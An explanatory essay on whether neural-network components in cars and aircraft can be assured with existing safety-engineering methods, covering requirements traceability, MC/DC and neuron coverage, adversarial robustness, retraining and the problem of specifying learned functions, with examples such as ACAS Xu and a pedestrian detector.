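# Do machine-learned components need new safety paradigms, or do they fit existing software engineering?

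## How safety-critical software is assured, and what the dispute is about

Safety-critical software is software that can injure people or damage property or the environment if it malfunctions. It runs in flight controls, car brakes, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems. Over several decades, the industries that build these systems have developed methods of assurance, meaning the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Nearly all of these methods rely on the software being conventional, meaning that people wrote it, or generated it from models they wrote, to meet stated requirements. Manufacturers now also want to use learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, chiefly for tasks such as recognising objects in camera images, where nobody knows how to write the rules. Engineers disagree about whether the established methods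 can cover learned components.

No system is free of risk, so a system is "acceptably" safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses this definition, and defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. In commercial aviation the tolerated level is very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on airline jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

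### One function from hazard to test

A car's speed limiter is simple enough to follow all the way through. The driver sets a maximum speed, and the limiter holds the engine back once the car reaches it. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways in which the system could cause harm. Here it yields at least two. The limiter may fail to act, so that a driver who relies on it enters a bend too fast, or it may cut the power just when the driver needs to accelerate out of another vehicle's path. From these hazards the engineers derive a requirement on the whole system, sensor and engine included: when the car exceeds the set speed by more than 2 km/h, the limiter shall remove engine torque within half a second, unless the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. (The figures are invented for the illustration.)

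The software requirement covers part of that requirement and leaves less room for interpretation. It requires the torque request to be zero in every 10-millisecond cycle in which the limiter is on, the measured speed is more than 2 km/h above the set speed, and the pedal is not fully down. A programmer turns this into a line like `if limiter_on and speed > set_speed + 2 and not pedal_down: torque = 0`. A second engineer checks the line against the requirement and would notice, for instance, if the set speed were stored in miles per hour.

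Testers take both the tests and their expected results from the requirement, not the code. For example, with the limiter set to 90 km/h, the torque request must be zero at 93 km/h but unchanged at 91. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, a measure called structural coverage. A strict form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome on its own. The limiter's three conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one in which all three conditions hold and the torque request drops to zero, and three that each reverse a single condition and leave the torque request unchanged. Aviation practice requires MC/DC for the most critical software.

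If no requirement-based test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. In *Scientific Certification*, the computer scientist Rushby reports a view that the real purpose of MC/DC is to force engineers to write very detailed requirements, since only tests derived from requirements count towards it.

Engineers also maintain traceability, which means keeping documented links in both directions between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If someone later wants to change the 2 km/h margin, they can follow the links to every line of code and test that needs another look, and back to the hazard that made the margin necessary.

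The sequence forms a V when drawn. Engineers move down the left side as they specify and build the software, then up the right side as they check each level against its specification on the left.

| Level | Going down: specify and build | Going up: check |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Hazards: excess speed, loss of power | Test drives, including overtaking |
| System | Remove torque within half a second, with a pedal override | Tests with the real sensor and engine |
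| Software | Exact condition for a zero torque request | Requirement-based tests, with structural coverage |
| Code | The line itself | Review |

According to the National Academies, this V-model is meant to find errors as early as possible, because an error found late costs far more to fix than one caught during requirements analysis.

In the V, safety analysis ends at the system requirements, according to Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification*. Below that point, apart from requirements that designers add along the way, the work is about correct implementation. Reviewers ask whether the limiter's line of code is correct, not whether it is safe, and rely on the hazard analysis to address safety.

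### Faults, verification and validation

If a wire in the limiter's speed sensor breaks after years of vibration, that is a random hardware failure. Engineers can estimate its rate from experience with many such wires, and they can fit a second sensor. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or implementation, and it takes effect every time its triggering conditions occur. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reproduces the official definition from the international functional safety standard, under which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate a systematic failure. Adding a second computer running the same program would not help, because if the programmer had confused miles with kilometres, both computers would make the same error at the same time.

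Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. Engineers counter them with rigorous development, applying more rigour where failure would do more harm. Aviation grades this rigour by design assurance levels, from A, the strictest, to E.

Verification establishes that a product meets its requirements, and validation establishes that the requirements are the right ones. If the team had overlooked the hazard of lost power, a limiter without a pedal override would pass every verification step and still endanger a driver overtaking a lorry. (Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" to mean checks on held-back data while they develop a model.) In aviation, verification also aims to show with high confidence that developers have removed the errors that could lead to unacceptable failures, according to *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), a presentation from the avionics maker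 Rockwell Collins.

Five standards come up again and again:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the prevention of harm from malfunctions of electrical, electronic and programmable systems.
- ISO 26262 covers functional safety in road vehicles.
- ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles, where harm comes from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance is insufficient.
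- DO-178C gives guidance on airborne software; Rushby's remarks concern its predecessor, DO-178B.
- ARP4754 gives guidance on developing whole aircraft and their systems, one storey above DO-178C. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) supplements its revision B.

### Training, freezing and running a network

Suppose now that the limiter must set its own maximum by reading road signs through a camera. No one can write down which pixel values amount to a "50" in rain, at dusk or behind a branch. So engineers collect many images, label each with the correct limit and use them to train a neural network. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters start out arbitrary, so the first answers are useless. A loss function measures how far the answers are from the labels, and the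 training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

A complex vision model has millions or billions of parameters, and the National Academies point out that training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even a loss of zero on the training images would not guarantee that the model handles new images correctly.

When the engineers are satisfied, they freeze the parameters and install the network in the car. There it no longer learns, and only applies fixed arithmetic to each image to produce a speed limit. Networks are trained on powerful computers but run on small embedded ones. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn that differences between the two can introduce subtle discrepancies. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

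Some neural networks keep learning while in use. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with an adaptive neural network in its flight controls, which was meant to let the pilot fly with normal inputs even after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. Engineers checking such a controller have to consider how its behavior may change as well as how it behaves now. Ladkin quotes two specialists who describe the approach at the time as Monte Carlo simulation, which means running many randomly varied trials, in this case over the whole range of possible states.

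The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction, between "learned" and "learning" AI, in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Developers can assure a learned, or frozen, model before use as part of the ordinary design process, but must assure each updated version again. Nobody can qualify every version of a model that learns in operation, so assurance would have to cover the learning itself, which the FAA regards as a research topic. The dispute is mostly about frozen networks, so "learned component" means a frozen one from here on unless otherwise stated.

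### Three positions

The most conservative answer is that existing practice can accommodate learned components. A frozen network is a program that should give the same answer for the same image on the same hardware. Its errors therefore resemble systematic faults, and engineers have long built safe systems from parts with such faults. They would set a requirement for the sign reader, test the reader against it, and have the rest of the system guard against the remaining errors, for example by comparing each reading with the speed limit stored in a map.

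*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft aviation standard by the American and European bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE, takes a version of this view. It states that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues on a 2024 expert seminar, makes the argument at the system level: safety is a property of the whole system, so a learned part should not radically change how engineers analyse it.

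Avionics makers lean furthest in this direction. Collins, for example, reached agreement with the FAA, through the agency's existing project-by-project process, on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The example is limited because the function only gives advice, it sits at level D, and Collins still had to supply new kinds of evidence about training data and the trained model. The agreement supports using the existing process as a framework, but it does not show that every method within it still works.

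Some people would extend existing practice only where it falls short for learned components, and the FAA is close to this position. Its principle is to use existing requirements and methods "except where they are found to be inadequate". It expects its general regulations on aircraft systems to suffice for learned components, but it finds the detailed guidance on software inadequate. The problem lies below Rushby's dividing line, between the requirement to report the limit on the sign and the perhaps ten million numbers that implement it. A designer cannot derive those numbers from the requirement step by step, and a reviewer has nothing in between to check, so the numbers cannot be traced back to the requirement.

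Structural coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. Engineers could reach full coverage with one photograph of a road sign and learn almost nothing from the test.

AVSI (2020), an aerospace research consortium, described machine learning as fundamentally different from traditional systems and existing guidance as hard to apply to it. A year later, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explained why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. To address this, SAE International and EUROCAE presented a draft that adds a layer between the aircraft-level and software-level standards and leaves those standards unchanged. Its first issue covers only frozen models trained on labelled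 data, and nothing above level C. European regulators have taken a similar approach with "learning assurance", which adapts development assurance to data and training.

Functional safety engineers and SOTIF specialists mostly belong in this camp too; ISO 21448 is itself an extension, complementing methods that look only for malfunctions. How far an extension has to go may depend on the model. A 2022 draft of the international guidance on AI in functional safety, from which the functional safety specialist Ladkin prints an extract, applies the existing standards to models that engineers built by hand, and sometimes to learned models that engineers can analyse afterwards. It reserves different approaches for models too complex to understand, which often include neural networks. Ladkin is not reassured. He writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings resist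 analysis, and that statistical evaluation of safety-related software remains controversial.

Others conclude that assurance of learned components must rest on entirely different concepts. Their best argument comes from the same seminar as the systems argument for continuity. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that engineers have validated theories of how conventional components operate. Hardware obeys physical laws and software obeys logical ones, and these laws indicate what to control and test. No comparable theory exists for learned models. If that is right, new rules about data and training may regulate things whose effect on safety nobody has established. The participants concluded that learned components should be confined to low-criticality functions for now, while engineers gain experience with them.

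Machine-learning researchers who favour replacement tend to be more hopeful, and look to statistics. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical form of certification, partly because formal verification, the mathematical proof that a network has a given property, is NP-complete. In the worst case, the effort required by every known method grows explosively with the size of the network. The paper puts the practical limit for formal verification at a few thousand neurons. Under the statistical approach, engineers would measure how often the sign reader errs under stated conditions, rather than ask whether it is correct. They would attach a confidence to the figure and design the car to tolerate errors at that rate. The complexity argument is a reason not to rely on formal verification for large networks, but it is no reason to abandon hazard analysis or system requirements, so someone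 who wants to extend current practice could accept it in full.

Almost everyone in this dispute wants to keep the upper part of the V. They disagree about what can replace line-by-line correctness in the lower part, and whether engineers should count the replacement as an addition to their discipline or as a new one. Some of the disagreement also comes from different professional backgrounds. The National Academies found that machine-learning and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and minimal contact with one another.

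### Cost, delay and accidents

Assurance is expensive even for conventional software. *A Practical Approach To Modified Condition/decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many aviation developers called the cost of MC/DC alone exorbitant. If a learned component must meet new objectives as well as all the old ones, including those that reveal nothing about it, its maker pays for both. Disagreement between regulators adds further cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect that separate American and European demands would duplicate certification work and probably make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. Aircraft would then also lose functions that could improve safety, such as detecting unforeseen obstacles. Bezzecchi and colleagues write as manufacturers with products to certify, but the FAA also calls uncertainty about acceptable methods a barrier to the market.

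That uncertainty remains. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. In September, it had yet to respond to the comments or publish a second proposal, for individual areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The joint standard is also delayed. The committee aimed for June 2026, but EUROCAE now gives the end of December as its target.

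Learned components came into use on the roads before there was an agreed method for assuring them. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her. By Ladkin's account, the system kept changing and resetting its classification of her in the last five seconds, and braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. Uber had disabled the braking system installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. By then, Uber's 40 test vehicles had been in 37 incidents in a year and a half, many of them collisions. An engineer who thinks existing practice is sufficient can point to the disabled braking system, which anyone doing a competent hazard analysis should have questioned. The unstable classification is harder to fit into existing practice, because it could have happened without any part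 breaking or any line of code departing from its requirement.

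## What distinguishes a neural network from conventional code

Hazardous systems already contain plenty of software whose behaviour depends on numbers that nobody wrote by hand. An engine controller uses a large table to determine how much fuel to inject, and calibration engineers filled in that table from measurements on a test bench. The filter that smooths a noisy speed signal may have coefficients that a program fitted to recorded drives. Much flight-control code comes from a generator that translates block diagrams into C that few people ever read. A neural network looks very strange next to a few lines of handwritten logic like the speed limiter's, but some of the peculiarities that people attribute to networks also occur in these programs, and engineers know how to deal with them there.

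### Repeatability

People often call neural networks non-deterministic. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of a project that included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, lists repeatability among the obstacles to certification. It doubts the repeatability even of networks that no longer learn, "since the internal states may not be fully understood". This confuses repeating a result with understanding it. Since a frozen network only applies fixed arithmetic, it repeats its answer to the same image whether or not anyone can explain that answer. (Some networks carry information over from earlier images. They repeat their outputs if the whole sequence is the same, as a filter does.)

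Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of machine-learned systems as "neither random nor unpredictable", but determinism implies only that they are not random. A program that scrambles passwords is deterministic, yet nobody can predict its output without running it. Determinism lets engineers reproduce a failure they saw in a test, but it doesn't help them predict how the system will handle images they have not tried.

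Neural networks' reputation for randomness has some basis. Training usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the images, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, though each is repeatable once frozen. Rounding also causes variation. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals 0.6. A graphics processor that splits a long sum among many cores may add the terms in a different order each time, which changes the last digits. Conventional numerical software has the same problem on the same hardware, and fixing the order of addition solves it for both.

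A network can change when developers move it from the training computer to the one in the car. To make it fit, they often store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, or prune the connections that contribute least. AVSI reports that developers can often prune more than 90% of a network with minimal effect on performance. But pruning changes many outputs slightly, so an image that the network only just classified as "50" may come out as "80". AVSI's comparison of pruning to removing dead code is too generous, because deleting code that never runs leaves every output unchanged.

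Developers also write conventional programs on one machine and run them on another, so networks differ from conventional code only in degree here. Testing on the final hardware addresses the risk in both cases. AVSI's proposed process runs a separate set of data through the finished hardware, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, European guidance expects applicants to document each transformation and show that it does not degrade the model.

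### Size and opacity

A component's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to assure. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, originally stored its advice in an enormous lookup table. Researchers then trained small neural networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. AVSI describes a version with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons, the units that compute a network's intermediate values. Computer scientists used the Reluplex algorithm to verify safety properties of these networks mathematically.

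Networks that process images are harder to verify because of their size. AVSI notes that even a simple one for handwritten digits may have 630,016 neurons. One successor to the verification tool Reluplex was up to 200 times faster, and another was 20 times faster than that, but nobody had demonstrated either on a real system when AVSI wrote. A conventional program of similar size is easier to verify because engineers can divide it into modules, each with its own requirement, and they have no comparable way to divide a trained network.

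Opacity is the more serious objection, though learning parameters from data, as with the tuned filter, is not a problem in itself. AVSI exempts machine learning that serves only as a design aid, such as an algorithm that searches for the best feedback gains for a flight controller. Once engineers have fixed the gains, they verify the controller in the usual way, including by its gain and phase margins, which measure how far the control loop is from instability. They don't need to know why the algorithm chose a gain of 3.7 over 3.5, because control theory predicts how the loop will behave with either. Engineers have no comparable theory for predicting a large network's behaviour from its parameters.

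Each entry in a lookup table means something by itself. If the table gives a fuel quantity for 3,000 revolutions per minute and half throttle, a reviewer can compare it with the measurement. DO-178C classes such data as "parameter data items" and sets separate verification objectives for them. In principle a network's weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) could go into the same category, but a reviewer would have nothing to compare any single weight with. According to AVSI, engineers can extract the whole set of weights and connections, but it does not describe the intended behaviour.

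Generated code can be as unreadable as a list of weights, but each piece of it corresponds to a block in a diagram that a person drew. Engineers either check the translation from diagram to code or qualify the generator, which means showing that they can rely on it. Training adjusts weights until the network's outputs fit the examples, rather than translating a design. Whether anyone could write the equivalent of the diagram for a sign reader is a separate question. A neural network therefore differs in kind from the filter, the table and the generated code, at least until interpretability researchers can explain what the parts of a large network do.

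### One test that runs every line

A very small network shows how this affects testing. Suppose a car has two speed sensors, and an alarm must sound when their readings, a and b, differ by more than 5 km/h. Two hidden neurons are enough. Each multiplies the readings by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero:

```
h1 = max(0, w1*a + w2*b)
h2 = max(0, w3*a + w4*b)
y  = w5*h1 + w6*h2
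alarm = (y > 5)
```

With the weights 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, h1 is the amount by which a exceeds b, h2 is the amount by which b exceeds a, and y is the difference between the readings. If the last weight is −1 instead, the alarm never sounds when b is higher.

| Readings a, b | h1 | h2 | y, correct network | y, faulty network | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 (alarm) | 10 (alarm) | Alarm |
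| 50, 52 | 0 | 2 | 2 (silent) | −2 (silent) | Silent |
| 50, 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 (alarm) | −10 (silent) | Alarm |

The test in the top row runs all four lines of both networks, and both give the right output, so the faulty network passes with 100% structural coverage. Its code is identical to the other network's, and the error is in a number that the coverage tool does not examine. AVSI compares this kind of measurement to judging operating systems by the coverage of the hypervisor, the program that runs several of them on one machine.

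A programmer would more likely have written `if a > b: d = a - b`, followed by `else: d = b - a`. Full coverage then requires at least one test in which `a` is not the higher reading. If the programmer had mistakenly typed `a - b` in both branches and the tester had picked 50 and 52, the tests would have missed the error despite full coverage. But a reviewer would probably notice that the branches were the same.

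Full code coverage can leave errors undetected in a lookup table, just as it can in a neural network, because the first query can execute the whole lookup routine even if every other entry is wrong. Engineers compensate by checking the table's entries, but they cannot do the equivalent for a large network.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed a substitute. They found that a single random input usually ran 100% of a network's code but activated less than 10% of its neurons. So they defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test:

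neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

In the alarm network, with a threshold of zero and only the hidden neurons counted, the readings 60 and 50 activate h1 but not h2, so coverage is 50%. To activate h2, the tester has to try a case in which b is higher, which is the kind of case the first test missed. But the readings 50 and 52 are enough to activate h2. Together, the two tests give 100% neuron coverage, and both networks pass them, so the fault goes undetected.

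Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the activation threshold. In a small example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same activations yield 67% coverage at a threshold of zero and 17% at 0.75.

Other researchers refined the count. One variant divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts the neurons that the tests push outside that range. Other measures are modelled on MC/DC. One of these, described in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), checks whether the tests produce every combination of active and inactive neurons in each pair of successive layers.

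Pei and colleagues' tool altered images to activate new neurons while making several networks trained for the same task disagree. Across 15 networks, it found an error about once a second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left in a picture of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version. However, coverage may not explain these results. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that tests of this kind find faults mainly because they search for inputs that fool the network.

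Later experiments support that suspicion. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and a score for how well networks withstand small input changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage went with less natural images. They warn against generating tests in order to raise neuron coverage, though they do not call the measure useless.

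Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, also found no steady relation between a network's coverage and its quality. They suggest that a program's behaviour is largely discrete, so reaching a new statement means exercising a new function, whereas a network's behaviour is continuous and may depend on the whole pattern of activity. They treat the link between code coverage and quality in conventional software as well established, but Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that code coverage may not correlate with defect detection either.

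If they are right, neuron coverage does not meet a standard that code coverage might not meet either. In aviation, though, engineers also use code coverage to find gaps in the tests and requirements. An inactive neuron does not reveal such a gap, because no requirement determines when it should be active.

Recent measures have not solved the problem. Neural Coverage, one of the leading ones, uses the spread of neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this measure can fall as testers add tests. Two tests that produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron have a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Its inventors ignore tests that reduce the total, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments.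 The measure also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that, for language models, inputs designed to cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs containing harmless noise. Most of the coverage measures reflected how varied a set of tests was, which can help testers avoid near-duplicates. But *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that, even with a much better measure, high coverage may only mean that the test images have the same gaps and biases as the training images.

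### Small changes and unfamiliar inputs

Testers of conventional software cannot try every input, so they pick representatives. They assume that similar inputs either all trigger a failure or all don't, which *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calls homogeneity. For the speed limiter, a test at 93 km/h can stand in for tests at 94 and 95. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, show that this assumption fails for neural networks. AVSI reproduces a picture of a butterfly that a network labels "hook" or "claw" after a barely visible change.

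Conventional programs can be just as abrupt. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only when its input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef, one value out of about 4.3 billion. And some abruptness is necessary. By AVSI's definition, a classifier f is robust at an input x if

f(x + Δ) = f(x) for every change Δ no larger than ε

where ε is a size that the engineers choose. Only a classifier that gives the same output for everything could meet this condition everywhere, because any other classifier has a boundary between its classes. The limiter has one at 2 km/h above the set speed, where the requirement puts it.

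Conventional code and neural networks differ in how engineers can find the boundaries where behaviour changes. A jump in a program's output usually comes from a comparison that someone can read, and a coverage tool would show that no test had reached the deadbeef branch. In an image network, all the weights together determine the boundaries, and nobody has a list of them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* reports that adversarial examples are pervasive in the space that coverage measures divide up, while natural images are very sparse there. Correctly classifying one image is therefore little evidence that the network will classify similar images correctly.

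Some training methods make it possible to prove that a network is robust around particular examples. AVSI reviewed two such methods, and neither guaranteed a proof for every training example or offered useful guidance on choosing ε. It is also possible to require too much robustness, since a network whose output never changes is perfectly robust.

How much this matters on the road is debatable. AVSI considers adversarial examples unlikely to occur spontaneously, but takes them as a warning that natural variation might have similar effects. The darker road picture is better evidence for concern than the butterfly example, because real roads get darker every evening.

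Every function fitted to data is unreliable on inputs unlike that data, but the usual protection against this is much harder to build for a network that processes images. A curve fitted to an engine's fuel demand between 1,000 and 5,000 revolutions per minute may give a negative quantity at 7,000. Engineers prevent this with a range check, which holds the last valid value or reports a fault. A range check on pixels would achieve very little, because each pixel of a snow-covered sign has a brightness between 0 and 255, like every pixel in the training images, and only the combination is new. AVSI lists many conditions that could produce such combinations, including fog, icing and a scratched lens.

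Held-back test images may not reveal that a network has learned the wrong feature if they come from the same collection as the training images. AVSI illustrates this with the story of a military network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but had really learned to distinguish overcast days from sunny ones. The story may be untrue, since the web page AVSI cites for it has "urban legend" in its title. But the mechanism is plausible, and a tester with only those photographs could not have detected it.

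### Repairing an error

If the limiter's code treats miles as kilometres, a programmer corrects one line and follows the traceability links to the tests that need repeating. Correcting a wrong entry in a lookup table changes only the results that depend on that entry. The alarm network is as easy to repair, because its neurons have known meanings and the fault is one weight with the wrong sign.

When a network misreads snow-covered signs, its developers know of no weight that contains the mistake. They normally add pictures of snowy signs to the training data and retrain the network, which may change any of its parameters. Yan and colleagues call retraining the counterpart of fixing a bug. When they retrained networks on errors found by coverage-guided methods, the networks became more robust against those methods but remained vulnerable to projected gradient descent, an attack that uses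 the network's gradients to find the most damaging small change to an input. Retraining against that attack helped against it, but not against the coverage-guided methods. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication, also found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had uncovered.

Pei and colleagues improved the accuracy of some networks by up to 3% by retraining them on the errors they had found. Accuracy is an average over images, so it can rise even if the retrained network misclassifies some images that the old one classified correctly.

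Repairs to conventional software also introduce new errors, which Yan and colleagues explicitly leave aside when they say that each fixed bug improves a program. But a car maker can usually explain why a change to the speed limiter cannot affect the door locks, and so keep the old evidence about the locks. Neural networks differ in kind because nobody can explain why retraining a network on one kind of sign cannot affect how it reads another. Correcting a single misread sign therefore puts the evidence for all the others in doubt. AVSI, like the FAA, expects makers to assure each retrained version again, which makes corrections expensive.

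### The gap analyses of 2020 and 2021

Two aviation studies used observations like these to argue for new guidance. Specialists from manufacturers, suppliers and public agencies reviewed more than 150 papers for *AFE 87*, completed in May 2020, and found little research on safety assurance. AVSI concluded that machine learning might make it impossible to meet some objectives of DO-178C, such as those for low-level requirements, the detailed requirements from which programmers write code. It also warned that traceability and coverage analysis cannot rule out unintended functions in a network, and it called the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient".

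The other study, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, also numbered EUROCAE ER-022), appeared on 30 April 2021. It evaluated the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems by comparing them with a typical machine-learning development process, and outlined what a new standard would have to contain.

The list of reasons has since become shorter. In *ML meets aerospace* (2024), Luettig, Akhiat and Daw still judge that current standards do not apply directly. The reasons in their summary are the specification of behaviour through data, the uncertainty of the models and the limits of verification that looks inside the software; repeatability is no longer among them. The recommendation has changed less. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research done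 between 2021 and 2024, again calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

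## Whether a learned function can be specified

Behind Luettig and colleagues' point that data specify a learned component's behaviour is an argument in three steps:

1. Engineers verify a component by comparing its behaviour with a specification, which fixes what counts as a correct output for every input the component may receive.
2. For some functions, such as detecting pedestrians, nobody can write such a specification.
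3. So nobody can verify, in this sense, a component that performs one of these functions.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) notes that ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, assumes that engineers specify a component's safety requirements completely. The paper scores the methods the standard recommends by whether they would still work without a specification or without a readable implementation. By this count, a missing specification limits testing much more than an unreadable implementation does. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would no longer work, even if engineers could read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods would still work, but only 26% of the verification methods would.

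A specification can be called complete if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input. Few conventional requirements are complete. One speed limiter, for example, had to remove engine torque within half a second, so removing it after 0.1 or 0.4 seconds would be correct. Verification needs only a rule for deciding whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. Nobody has such a rule for detecting pedestrians in camera images, but one exists for some other learned functions.

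### A table as the specification

The drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is the standard example. Its lookup table covers about 120 million situations, each defined by the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each situation, the table holds five scores, one for flying on and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the advice with the highest score. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage from over 2 GB to 2.4 MB. They then ran the network on every situation in the table, so they could count rather than estimate how often its advice differed from the table's. It differed in 2.02% of situations.

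An overall figure may not show where the errors are. With an ordinary loss function, the network reproduced the table's turn advice only 72–74% of the time. The two best scores are often close, so a small error can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues raised this rate to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily when they favoured the wrong advice.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for five of the 45 smaller networks that researchers commonly use as a benchmark. The five networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of the situations that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57–70% of those that did. Boniol and colleagues' tables cover roughly 450 million situations, nearly four times as many as Julian and colleagues', so the networks may come from a different version of the table, which could explain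 part of the disagreement.

If engineers can find every deviation, they can also correct them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified open-source versions of the system, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. Before running the network, the system checks a "safety net", a small table of the situations that the network gets wrong. The networks reproduced 99.65% and 97.77% of the original tables on average, and the safety nets supplied the rest. The networks were trained and tested on the same data, which is normally a serious mistake but does no harm here because the data include every situation on the grid.

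Real aircraft also fly between the grid points. The system rounds their state to the nearest grid point, so the guarantee covers the rounded state. The horizontal version fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues expect a safety net for the full system to be much larger.

ACAS Xu is about the best case for verifying a learned component because tables already specify its function completely, but that also makes it a rather weak case for using one. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers should have to write a conventional program wherever they can completely specify the requirement. Boniol and colleagues in effect did this for ACAS Xu by turning the tables into binary decision diagrams, which are networks of yes-or-no questions with shared branches. This compressed each 944 MB table to less than 3 MB without changing any of the advice. However,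 their version drops the scores, which the system needs when it has to deal with several intruders at once.

### What counts as a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki consider two conditions for identifying pedestrians. The first is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This misses pedestrians who are in wheelchairs or whose heads are behind a branch. They also suggest that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall, which rules out lorries but not postboxes. Even the height limit is only nearly right, since a child on a tall man's shoulders can exceed it. More conditions about bodies do not help much, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

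Pedestrians are hard to specify for two reasons. The class has no sharp boundary, and nobody can write down which pixel values show a pedestrian. Speed-limit signs are a clearly defined class because regulations fix their shape, colours and lettering, but the pixel values that show one are just as hard to write down.

The lack of a specification would be just as much of a problem for a handwritten detector. Engineers turned to learning partly because they had no specification, so the argument counts more against automating perception than against learning itself. But a handwritten detector would at least contain rules that a reviewer could criticise, such as one requiring two legs.

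Almost anyone can still point to the pedestrians in a photograph of a street, so testers have a correct answer for every image they label. A detector can therefore be tested on labeled images, even though the argument rules out checking it against a general rule.

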